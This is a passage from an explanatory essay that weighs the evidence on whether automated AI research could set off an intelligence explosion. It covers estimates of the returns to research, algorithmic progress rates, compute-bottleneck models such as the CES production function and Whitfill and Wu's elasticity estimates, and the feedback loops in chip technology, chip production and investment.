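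Money is one reason such delays might shrink. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a scenario in which a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run does a knowledge worker's job and earns $20 or even $200 an hour. Profits like that would attract trillions of dollars and give companies a strong reason to reorganise around AI. Companies could pay for more trials at once and for quicker paperwork, but finding out whether a patient is still healthy after five years would still take five years.

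Yudkowsky suggests that a sufficiently capable AI could design its own biological machinery and do without most of the human economy. That would get around slow institutions, but the suggestion depends on the superintelligence whose arrival is in question.

The more serious limitation is that slow institutions need not slow recursive self-improvement. An AI company can try a new training method without waiting for a hospital, a court or most of its customers. Kapoor and colleagues do not claim otherwise, and they take recursive self-improvement seriously. They plan regular tests of whether AI can do open-ended research.

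The events of 2026 have barely weakened their view of institutions, and Narayanan's programming example supports it, since the benefit to people who use the software remains unclear. Smith now doubts that the explosion is the right thing to argue about. In his introduction to Naam's essay, he wrote that the AI of 2040 would look "godlike" with or without one. Slow adoption offers little protection against people who want to misuse AI, since criminals don't wait for a regulator's approval. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to be widely available, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence.

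## Does AI labour outpace the rising difficulty of new ideas?

Much of the disagreement is about the value of r, the returns to research. If r is above 1, an automated workforce running on a fixed supply of chips grows faster than ideas get harder to find, and progress accelerates. Researchers have estimated r for the US economy, for several kinds of software and, more roughly, for AI, and some of their estimates are above 1 and some below.

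### More research for the same progress

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find is the 2020 paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They compared the growth of various technologies with the growth of the research behind them. According to a summary by Cunningham and colleagues, steady progress in fields from farming to computer chips has needed ever more research effort.

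*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) re-examines the figures for the US economy. From 1948 to 2014, productivity (the output from given amounts of labour and capital) grew by 1.41% a year, or about 2.5-fold overall, while research grew by 5.15% a year, or nearly 30-fold. Dividing productivity growth by research growth gives an r of about 0.27, close to the 0.32 that Bloom and his co-authors reported. At an r of 0.3, the total research ever done has to grow tenfold for productivity to double. An automated workforce that only doubled each time productivity doubled would fall further and further behind.

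These figures assume that the research caused the growth. Erdil and colleagues tested this and found surprisingly little support, and they couldn't rule out that the research had no effect. Productivity and research rose so closely together that 67 years of data constrain the two exponents, λ and β, about as much as three unrelated years would. The measure of research is also crude, since it divides spending on intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. When measured effort grows but progress stays steady, discoveries may be getting harder, or the measure of effort may be bad.

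Ideas can get harder to find in a field where r is still far above 1, as they have in chips. Forethought cites an earlier estimate by Davidson that r has been about 7 for computing hardware, and about 5 for graphics processors (the type of chip most used for AI) from 2006 to 2022. These values may be somewhat too high, but even at half of them, each doubling of research has produced several doublings of computing per dollar. The growing number of chip researchers shows that β is above zero, but not whether r is above 1.

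### Measuring r for software

Estimating r for software requires data on both efficiency and research effort. In computer vision, the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved every nine months from 2012 to 2022. Erdil and colleagues measured effort by counting the people who published papers on the subject, and that number doubled about every 13 months. Efficiency therefore doubled about 1.45 times each time the number of authors doubled.

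This simple division works well only if both quantities have grown steadily for a long time. Erdil and colleagues therefore also added random variation to the Jones equation and fitted it to the data, which gives a range of plausible values.

| Field | Period | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 2015–2019 | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
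| SAT solvers (programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true) | 1997–2018 | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1998–2018 | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
| Computer chess | 2013–2024 | 0.8 | 0.6–1.1 |

The range for chess is approximate, based on a standard error of 0.15. Only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and that estimate has an especially weak basis. The researchers derived its two-year doubling time by combining the usual two-year doubling of hardware with another paper's remark that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

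For every field except chess, the researchers had only one figure for total progress. Their starting assumptions gave r a 90% chance of lying between 0.03 and 37, and the single figure narrowed that range a great deal. But one figure can't show whether the Jones equation describes the field.

The chess data are much better, with 255 measurements of the efficiency of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, and daily counts of the tests its developers ran on proposed changes. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, three times the fitted value. The fitted equation implies that 23% more testing each year could sustain only about 19% growth in efficiency. Stockfish improved faster than that, partly because its efficiency jumped in 2020 when its developers added a small neural network. Several estimates for AI also divide recent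 growth rates, so they could be too high for the same reason.

Even the chess result has a weakness, because people may do more testing when a project looks promising. Effort would then result from progress as well as cause it.

How quickly progress would accelerate is even more uncertain, because it depends on λ and β separately. For computer vision, the central values are λ = 1.41 and β = 0.99, close to those Chan and colleagues used to forecast a tenfold speed-up in about 17 months. But the 90% range for λ runs from 0.3 to 6.0. Erdil and colleagues also cite a review of many earlier studies that found fairly strong diminishing returns to extra research effort, which suggests a λ below 1. An r above 1 is therefore much easier to defend than the 17-month forecast.

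### Why the estimates fall on both sides of 1

In Forethought's 2025 report, Eth and Davidson add to these results a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The median type of algorithm improved by 28% a year on problems with large datasets, while US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, so r would be about 4. They urge particular caution with this figure.

They then adjust for the same gaps in the data as Davidson and Houlden. Improvements made after training could raise r by up to a factor of two, and new abilities could raise it by up to another factor of two, which gives a range of roughly 1 to 4 for AI software. Assuming a fixed stock of chips, they lower the range to 0.5 to 2, which includes Davidson and Houlden's middle value of 1.2.

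The low and high ends of the range for r lead to very different outcomes. Suppose that after full automation the first doubling of software takes a month, and that twice the workforce does twice the research. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and software doubles fewer than four times in the first year. If r is 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last, and the equation predicts infinite growth in under three and a half months.

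Much of this gap comes from decisions about what to count, so better statistics alone would not close it. Including new abilities raises r, but nobody has measured by how much, so the factor of two is a judgement. Counting authors leaves out the growth in their computing power, so it probably overstates r.

The estimate of r also depends on how the field is defined. In a young field, the number of specialists usually grows much faster than the number of people in the wider subject, because the specialists start from a smaller base. Counting only the specialists therefore gives a lower r. A careful researcher could defend choices that put r on either side of 1. The evidence makes values somewhat above 1 plausible for AI while the stock of chips is growing, but it doesn't settle what would happen if that stock were fixed.

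### How fast algorithms are improving

Estimates of the yearly gain in language models' algorithmic efficiency have risen. Researchers can't observe this gain directly, so they infer it from the part of capability growth that extra training compute doesn't explain.

Anson Ho of Epoch AI has worked on three of the main estimates. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) calls a 2024 paper by Ho and others the canonical estimate. The 2024 paper found that the computing power needed for a given capability fell about threefold each year from 2012 to 2023. It covered only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text.

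In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) later put the gain at about sixfold a year. They placed models and benchmarks on a single scale, so two models can be compared even if they never took the same test. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for a model's capability, uses the same method. In February 2026, Ho published an estimate of tenfold a year for all stages of training, which Cunningham and colleagues list alongside the older one.

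| Date of estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 7.6 months |
| December 2025 | Capability across many benchmarks | 6-fold | 4.6 months |
| February 2026 | All stages of training | 10-fold | 3.6 months |

The estimates in this table don't measure the same thing, so they don't prove that progress has accelerated. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and colleagues published another estimate for all stages of training, which was only 3.5-fold a year.

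MIRI's own figure is much higher, at 16- to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. It tracks how much less computing later models needed to match a level that an earlier model had reached. This is useful for measuring how quickly abilities spread to developers with less computing power, but it can overstate research progress. If the first model to reach some level used its computing wastefully, an ordinary successor will look like a huge advance.

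In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had been the dominant source of growth in capabilities in recent years, and that public estimates of the computing used for Claude models had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 calculations in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

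This matters for the outside estimates because outsiders attribute to algorithms only the progress that computing doesn't explain. If they overestimated how much computing Anthropic used, the true rate of algorithmic progress there could be higher than their figures.

But faster progress in algorithms doesn't necessarily mean a higher r. AI companies have also been putting more people, chips and AI into research, and Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for it. If efficiency grows twice as fast because research effort also grows twice as fast, r hasn't changed.

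### A test for today's feedback loop

Most of these estimates of r are meant to predict what happens after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop can already sustain itself while people still do much of the work. It can if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

returns to research × research gain per ECI point × ECI gain from better algorithms > 1

Here r again measures the returns to research, but research effort now combines people, chips for experiments and AI workers, weighted by company spending on each. Each year, staff at leading AI companies grew roughly two- to threefold and the total stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore assume that research effort tripled each year. According to the 2024 estimate, algorithmic efficiency also tripled each year, which makes r about 1.

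Better algorithms add about 6.5 ECI points for every 2.7-fold increase in algorithmic efficiency. (The factor 2.7 is the number e, which keeps the formula simple.) This estimate combines Epoch's data, in which doubling a model's training compute goes with a rise of about 4.5 ECI points, with Cunningham and colleagues' assumption that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as doubling compute. The assumption isn't quite true of algorithms that only help at large scale, although Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks they are unlikely to slow an explosion significantly.

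With these values, the loop sustains itself if each extra ECI point increases research effort by more than 1/6.5, or roughly 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to the newer model had made its research more than roughly 15% more productive.

This restates the earlier condition for fixed chips. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points, and at the critical value that gain doubles research effort. When r is 1, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles to keep progress at the same pace.

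To see how close companies are, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The newer model scores 16 points higher. As of early 2025, studies had found no clear benefit from using AI in software engineering, but in a spring 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point, compounded. By this estimate, the loop had a little over half the strength it needed.

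Under the formula, a loop of that strength would still eventually make algorithmic efficiency grow about 2.3 times as fast as it would without AI's help. Progress would speed up for a while and then settle at that higher rate. This assumes that outside inputs keep growing at a steady rate and that AI's help adds to them at 9% per point.

### Why the 9% is rough and probably rising

Cunningham and colleagues call the result a back-of-the-envelope calculation. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high because it comes from people's own impressions. It also describes how much faster people work, but research needs more than their work.

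A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Over the same 16 points, that would be only 2% to 4% per point, which would make the loop about 3.5 to 7 times too weak. Naam's estimate that the feedback is 5 to 10 times too weak is therefore less of an outlier than it first appears, and the choice of survey explains much of the difference.

A second estimate of the research gain leads to a similar conclusion. Older data on the trade-off between better models and more copies suggest that a gain of one ECI point is equivalent to having 15% to 30% more AI workers. AI workers are only one part of research, so Cunningham and colleagues multiply this figure by AI workers' share of research spending. At a share of 20%, each point would add 3% to 6% to research effort. Companies would have to spend at least half of their research budgets on AI workers to reach the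 critical value. If each point is equivalent to only 15% more workers, even spending the whole budget on them would fall just short. No AI company has published its share, and the 15% to 30% range combines results from two studies of different tasks and different generations of models.

The value for r could be wrong in the other direction, because Cunningham and colleagues use the threefold yearly gain in efficiency and newer estimates are higher. The table shows how the critical value changes under the newer rates, assuming research effort still triples each year.

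| Yearly gain in efficiency | Returns to research (r) | Research gain needed per ECI point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

If efficiency grew sixfold a year, the 9% estimate would be almost exactly at the critical value, and at tenfold it would be above it. But research effort has probably grown faster as well. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A fair comparison needs both growth rates for the same period, and Cunningham and colleagues defend their choice partly for this reason. If efficiency and research effort both grew tenfold a year, r would be 1 again and the critical value would return to 15%. The calculation shows which data would settle the question, but it is weak evidence that the loop is below the threshold today.

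The 9% is also an average over more than a year of rapid change. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, noting that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the first ten of the 16 points brought a 1.5-fold speed-up and the last six raised it to fourfold, the average would still be 9%. But the last six points would have added about 18% each, and the loop would already have crossed the threshold.

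For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They ask AI companies to publish data that would replace the guesses, including how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide their research spending, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

### When the easy gains run out

AI workers may also run out of improvements they can find. METR tested this in July 2026 with NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as quickly as possible. AI agents found cheap speedups at first, but after they had spent a few thousand dollars in a run, further spending brought almost nothing. The human competitors' labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, but their returns diminished much more slowly.

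Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty describe this pattern with an "apple-picking" model of AI research. The agents quickly pick the easy-to-find improvements, and then the returns to further search collapse.

If a tree has 100 apples and the current AI can reach 30 of them, a million copies will pick those 30 sooner than a thousand would, but none can reach the 31st. Further progress depends on whether the apples already picked help to build a taller AI. If the first 30 bring ten more within reach, those ten bring about three more, and so on, the picking stops at around 45. If each harvest instead leads to a larger one, the picking continues until all 100 are gone.

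In the Jones equation, more workers always bring more progress, even if duplicated effort reduces the gain. But in the apple-picking model, extra copies of the same AI eventually add nothing, which is a serious problem for the argument that going from thousands of researchers to millions would suddenly speed up research.

The model is less of a problem for feedback that comes from better AI, since each new generation may get further than the last. The NanoGPT evidence is also thin, because the agents' results come from a single run on a single task. A task with a fixed goal may have fewer improvements left to find than AI research as a whole.

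The same thing can happen on a larger scale if AI is good at improving only some parts of the process. Suppose training a model takes two steps that need equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient makes the whole process about 1.8 times as efficient. Making it a thousand times as efficient still makes the whole process slightly less than twice as efficient, because the other step needs as much computing as before. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed can get at most twice as fast.

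Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts". AI research would accelerate while AI worked through the parts it was good at, then slow until it learned to improve the rest. The loop could pass their test for self-sustaining acceleration during a spurt and fail it a year later.

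## Would a fixed supply of computing power stall the process?

Most estimates of r count researchers but not the chips they need for experiments. If the supply of chips is fixed, millions of AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

The extra researchers would still help at first. They could choose experiments more carefully, write faster code and stop failing experiments early. But once the experiments were about as informative as they could be, more thinking would add little. Ideas would keep getting harder to find, so each improvement would need more experiments than the last, and progress would slow. Davidson considers this the best objection to a software intelligence explosion (one driven by better algorithms alone) and tries to answer it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

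### A formula for bottlenecks

Both sides of this argument use the constant-elasticity production function, a standard economic formula for how two inputs combine into one output:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the speed of AI research, K is experimental compute and L is research labour, human or artificial. The weight α reflects the importance of compute, and ρ determines how easily labour can substitute for it. If K and L both equal 1 today, Y does too, so later values of Y are multiples of today's research speed.

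Suppose the two weights are equal, ρ is −0.2 and the stock of chips stays fixed. With ten times the labour, L^ρ is 10^−0.2, or about 0.63. The bracket comes to about 0.815, and raising that to the power 1/ρ = −5 gives a speed of 2.8. A thousand times the labour gives a speed of about 10. However much labour the company adds, the bracket never falls below 0.5, so the speed never exceeds 0.5^−5 = 32.

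| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No ceiling |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |

At ρ = 0 the formula reduces to the square root of K × L, so extra labour always helps. If ρ is negative, the speed has a ceiling. According to Davidson, economists' estimates of ρ for other industries range from −1.2 to −0.15, which imply ceilings of about 2 to 100. Researchers at Epoch AI used a value of about −0.4 from US manufacturing and argued that a software explosion would stop before efficiency improved tenfold.

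Progress can still be very fast under a ceiling. Aschenbrenner forecasts that a million times the research effort would make progress ten times as fast, which fits a ρ of about −0.3. His decade of progress in a single year is therefore compatible with a fairly tight bottleneck. But the bottleneck rules out self-sustaining acceleration, at least in the long run, because near the ceiling more AI researchers no longer make research faster, and the rising difficulty of ideas then slows progress.

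### Four companies and two answers

Factories may be a poor guide to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked at AI companies instead. Their 27 observations, each for one company in one year, cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024.

They estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how much a company changes its mix of inputs when prices change. If computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, the company uses about three times as much computing per researcher when σ is 0.5, and a hundred times as much when σ is 2. There is a ceiling if σ is below 1, but if it is above 1, labour and computing can replace each other easily enough to avoid one.

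Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. When Whitfill and Wu count all research computing as the input, they estimate σ at 2.58, which implies that a fixed supply of computing would not put a ceiling on progress.

They then try a different input, the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. As the models have grown, the price of these experiments has risen faster than wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing instead of staff, which suggests they couldn't do without the experiments. This version gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of large experiments grows with them.

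What happens after full automation depends on σ, because it changes the condition for acceleration:

- If σ is above 1, progress accelerates when λ is larger than β, as in the equation without experiments.
- If σ is exactly 1, λ times labour's weight has to be larger than β.
- If σ is below 1, β has to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find.

In that last case, a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

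Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. In the middle case, where labour and computing have equal weight, these fall to between 0.6 and 0.95, so progress would slow down in all three. (Forethought's middle value of 1.2 already includes a reduction for fixed chips.) The estimates are uncertain enough that r could still be above 1, but by much less than when experiments are left out. The same caution applies to Tadepalli's simulations, in which a software intelligence explosion happens 49% of the time, because they include the computing that runs AI researchers but not the computing for experiments.

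### Does an experiment have to be large?

The two versions also differ on how better algorithms affect experiments. Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 experiments, each using 1% as much computing as its largest training run. If algorithms become twice as efficient, it can run 200 equivalent experiments on the same chips. The supply of experiments then grows along with the supply of AI researchers, even though the supply of chips is fixed.

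But the company will probably also use the better algorithms to train a more capable model. If useful experiments have to grow with the model, each one needs as much computing as before, and the company is back to 100. The company could stop improving its largest model for a while and put the savings into experiments, but then its AI would only need less computing to run, without becoming more capable.

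The data don't settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu have better data for total computing, but if that version were correct, adding the size of the largest models to the calculation shouldn't have changed the answer. They repeated both estimates in several ways:

| Data used | σ for total computing | σ for large experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
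| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different method for computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case. That is true of the right-hand column, but the 0.89 in the other column is below 1, while the main estimate is above 1. With equal weights, a value of 0.89 would still cap the speed-up, though at a high level of roughly 300.

The estimate for large experiments has a more basic problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, even though this version is supposed to study that number. The estimate depends only on how staff numbers moved with prices and the size of models. They acknowledge that it could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time. I would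 not put much weight on either estimate, but the distinction between the two kinds of experiment is useful.

### Davidson's replies

Davidson argues that estimates from ordinary industries are weak evidence about AI research, because they usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, while an explosion would change it by many factors of ten. The formula supports his argument. Doubling labour multiplies output by 1.41 at ρ = 0 and by 1.38 at ρ = −0.4, a difference that would be very hard to measure. Increasing labour a millionfold multiplies output by 1,000 at ρ = 0 but by only 5.6 at ρ = −0.4. This weakens the case for a low ceiling without providing evidence that the ceiling is high.

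He also points out that bottlenecks look weaker in studies of longer periods, perhaps because firms find new ways to use plentiful labour. Fast-thinking AI might reorganise its research within days or weeks. But firms that reorganised over decades could also buy new machines, while here the supply of chips stays fixed.

Economic estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Their median answer was six times. If they are right, human talent would be enough to reach the ceiling implied by the manufacturing figure, so the true ceiling must be higher. The survey is weak evidence because it includes only eight guesses, but it is about AI research rather than manufacturing.

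Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. He reasons that, with today's chips, unlimited AI labour could optimise every piece of software, design much better experiments and think of better ideas to test. A washing-machine factory has no comparable room for improvement. But his figures are judgements, and he accepts that a sceptic could simply say the ceiling is low.

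His most important reply is that researchers may not need large experiments, because they can extrapolate from small ones. Whitfill and Wu include this possibility in their model. If an experiment a thousandth of the size is just as informative, a company can run a thousand times as many. But this one-time gain speeds up research without changing the condition for acceleration. To keep avoiding the bottleneck as their numbers grew, AI researchers would have to learn from experiments that were ever smaller relative to the largest model.

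Davidson thinks history supports him. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI computing, so there was enough computing for fewer and fewer experiments near that size. If those experiments had been essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it didn't. This is a good argument against the strictest version of the objection, in which labour can't replace large experiments at all. It is weaker against milder versions, because a leading company could keep up its own experiments by using a growing share of the world's computing. If Davidson is right about the trend and it also held inside the companies, it undermines Whitfill and Wu's assumption of a constant ratio.

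He adds that there may be several routes to better AI, and only one of them has to avoid the bottleneck. For example, some improvements come from better software around a finished model, which doesn't require a large training run. It is unclear how far such improvements can go without a better model. In a more fanciful example, an unlimited number of AI researchers do the arithmetic of an experiment in their heads. This shows that thought can replace computing in principle, but AI researchers also run on chips, and doing the arithmetic this way would take far more chips than running the experiment.

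Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that a bottleneck in this range is unlikely to block the early stages of an explosion. He gives a 10–40% chance that the effective computing behind AI training will grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

The reassurance about the early stages seems too strong. Forethought's simulation sets ρ to 0, and at its middle parameter values progress accelerates slightly after full automation. If ρ is −0.2, the initial 900-fold jump in research labour raises research effort about 10-fold instead of 30-fold. Each later doubling of the workforce speeds up progress by only about 8%, which is too little to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, so each doubling of efficiency takes about 10% longer than the last. Research would still be much faster than before full automation, but it would slow down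 from the first day.

### Algorithms that pay off at scale

Small experiments are less useful if the best ideas work only in large models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that this was true of much past progress. Ho and others (2024) had estimated that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions were responsible.

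In experiments that replaced a small transformer's modern components with older ones, one at a time, most changes made less than a twofold difference to efficiency. Together, the modern components and the transformer design made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the earlier type of language model. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so their benefits partly overlapped.

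The results changed when Gundlach and colleagues trained models of different sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach an easy target for predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extended these trends to the computing budgets of 2023 and estimated that an early transformer would be 352 times as efficient as an LSTM. A better balance between model size and training data, which researchers adopted in 2022, multiplied efficiency by another 3.7. These two changes account for more than ten of the nearly twelve doublings of efficiency that the study could reconstruct.

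Part of what looks like a steady stream of new ideas may be one old idea producing larger gains as computing power grows. The choice of baseline can even determine whether we measure any progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that all share one further improvement. Their algorithmic efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary transformers, because they are always twice as efficient as those.

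If training compute stopped growing, these automatic gains would stop too. Chan and colleagues warn that existing estimates of r may be too high because they come from years when compute grew quickly.

A company with a fixed supply of chips would also find it harder to recognise good ideas. An algorithm that looks mediocre in a small test might be excellent at full scale, and some might do worse than the old method until the model is large. For example, an influential 2020 rule for balancing model size and data was wrong, partly because the experiments behind it used small models.

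But the study itself needed only small experiments to show that the transformer's advantage grows with size. Its largest transformer had 29 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny by today's standards. That was enough because the study compared trends instead of single results. A company with millions of AI researchers could do the same for every promising idea. Both examples come from the same field within a few years of each other, so I don't think we can tell from history how reliable such extrapolation will be.

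Past progress may also understate how much algorithms could improve on fixed chips. The computing used for notable models was growing about fourfold a year, so companies had good reason to look for algorithms that would work better at larger scale. On fixed chips they would look for gains at the scale they already had, and they may have neglected many of these. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer was already about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM at the computing levels of 2017, the year it appeared. A new design with a similar advantage would be valuable immediately, even though fixed chips would keep that advantage from growing further.

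It is hard to tell from this evidence how many such gains remain. The improvements that work equally well at every size came to less than tenfold over the whole period, which could mean that few exist or that few people looked for them. The study stops in 2023, so it leaves out later reasoning models. It also includes no experiments on training data, which Patel and Han found to be a larger source of progress than model design. Its estimates for 2023 extrapolate very far from trends in tiny models, the kind of step that went wrong in 2020.

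### Where the computing goes

Companies already act as though experiments matter a great deal. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of it went to the final training runs of the models it released. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and other research. Final training took about 23% of research and development computing spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, both Chinese companies.

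These figures are hard to reconcile with Whitfill and Wu's assumption that research uses a third as much computing as training. Their ratio comes from a news report that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training models and $1 billion on "research compute amortization" in 2024. Epoch AI notes that it isn't clear what this term means. Much of the spending reported as training may have gone to experiments. If the ratio stayed constant, its size wouldn't affect their estimates of σ, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

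DeepSeek, a smaller company, came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute, as Epoch AI points out, so a shortage of chips doesn't rule out good research. But a company that follows the leader can learn from it which ideas work and skip many of the failed experiments, which an automated company at the front couldn't do.

Even people who expect an explosion assume that experiments will use more chips than the AI researchers themselves. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, the leading company uses 35% of its computing for experiments and only 5–10% to run its AI researchers, so moving chips from the researchers to experiments would gain little. Moving them away from customers would gain more. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its computing in 2025 about evenly between running models and research and development, so giving up every customer would roughly double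 the computing available for research. With ρ at −0.2, that would raise the ceiling from 32 to 64, but the company could do it only once. Companies can also buy more chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that computing spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

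## Chips, factories and investment as further feedback loops

A software intelligence explosion would be limited to existing chips. But AI could also design better chips, help build more of them and earn the money to pay for them. More computing power makes AI better, so each of these is also a feedback loop. These loops are slower than the software loop, but they could remove the chip shortage that might stall it.

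### Three loops and their delays

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms and training data. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips; TSMC, which manufactures them; and ASML, which makes the machines that print them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots do all the work of mining the raw materials and building and running the factories.

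Training a new model takes about three months, which is the main delay in the software loop. Better chip technology takes longer to have an effect. Manufacturers may need months to fit new equipment into their factories, and many more months to produce a large stock of the new chips. They can often skip the refitting if a new chip design works with their existing equipment. Building a new chip factory takes years.

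Forethought expects AI to take over the work in the same order. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can collect all the training data they need from their own staff. Much chipmaking knowledge passes from master to apprentice at other companies, and testing a new idea requires physical experiments. Factories also need advanced robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI.

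The earlier loops would keep running when the later ones started, so Forethought distinguishes three kinds of explosion:

| Explosion | Loops it needs | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible growth in effective computing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | Software | Months | 50% | 10^12-fold |
| AI-technology | Software and chip technology | Many months | 75% | 10^18-fold |
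| Full-stack | All three | Years | 90% | 10^23-fold |

The chances apply after AI has fully automated the work, and they leave out regulation and war. Forethought calls all these numbers very rough.

The chances rise down the table partly because hardware research has had high returns, with an r of about 5. AI would supply only the thinking in this research, so the returns to its contribution alone would be lower, but Forethought still considers an r above 1 likely.

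Factory production can grow exponentially without new ideas, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. Any improvement in the robots then makes growth accelerate, unless raw materials become scarce faster than innovation can compensate. Forethought gives this loop an 80% chance of accelerating by itself, the highest of the three loops, although it is also the slowest. That estimate is for factories whose entire supply chain, including mining, runs without people, and no such factory exists.

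### Paying for the next chips

A fourth loop already runs through AI companies' customers. More chips bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and, as Cunningham and colleagues note, can also pay for more training data. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, Epoch AI estimates, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) reports that the company's annualised revenue grew by $6 billion in February 2026 alone, and would have grown more with more computing power.

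The standard economic treatment of this loop is older than ChatGPT. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the latest form of automation, in which machines take over tasks in research as well as in ordinary production. Better technology raises output, some of the extra output pays for new machines, and the machines help to find better technology. In one of their examples, Aghion and colleagues show that growth heads for infinity at a finite date if

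% more capital from 1% better technology × % better technology from 1% more capital > 1

Both effects are measured after the economy has had time to adjust.

Capital now earns roughly a third of all income, which in this model means that machines do about a third of ordinary production. If technology improves by 1%, the extra output pays for machines that produce even more, and capital eventually grows by 1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5%. For the second effect, suppose that machines do all the research and that r is 0.32, the earlier estimate for the US economy. The product of the two effects is 1.5 × 0.32 = 0.48, less than half of the 1 needed for an explosion. If machines also did 70% of ordinary production, capital would grow by 1/(1 − 0.7) = 3.3%, and the product would be 1.07. In this example, automating research alone is not enough, but an explosion could begin while people still did almost a third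 of ordinary production.

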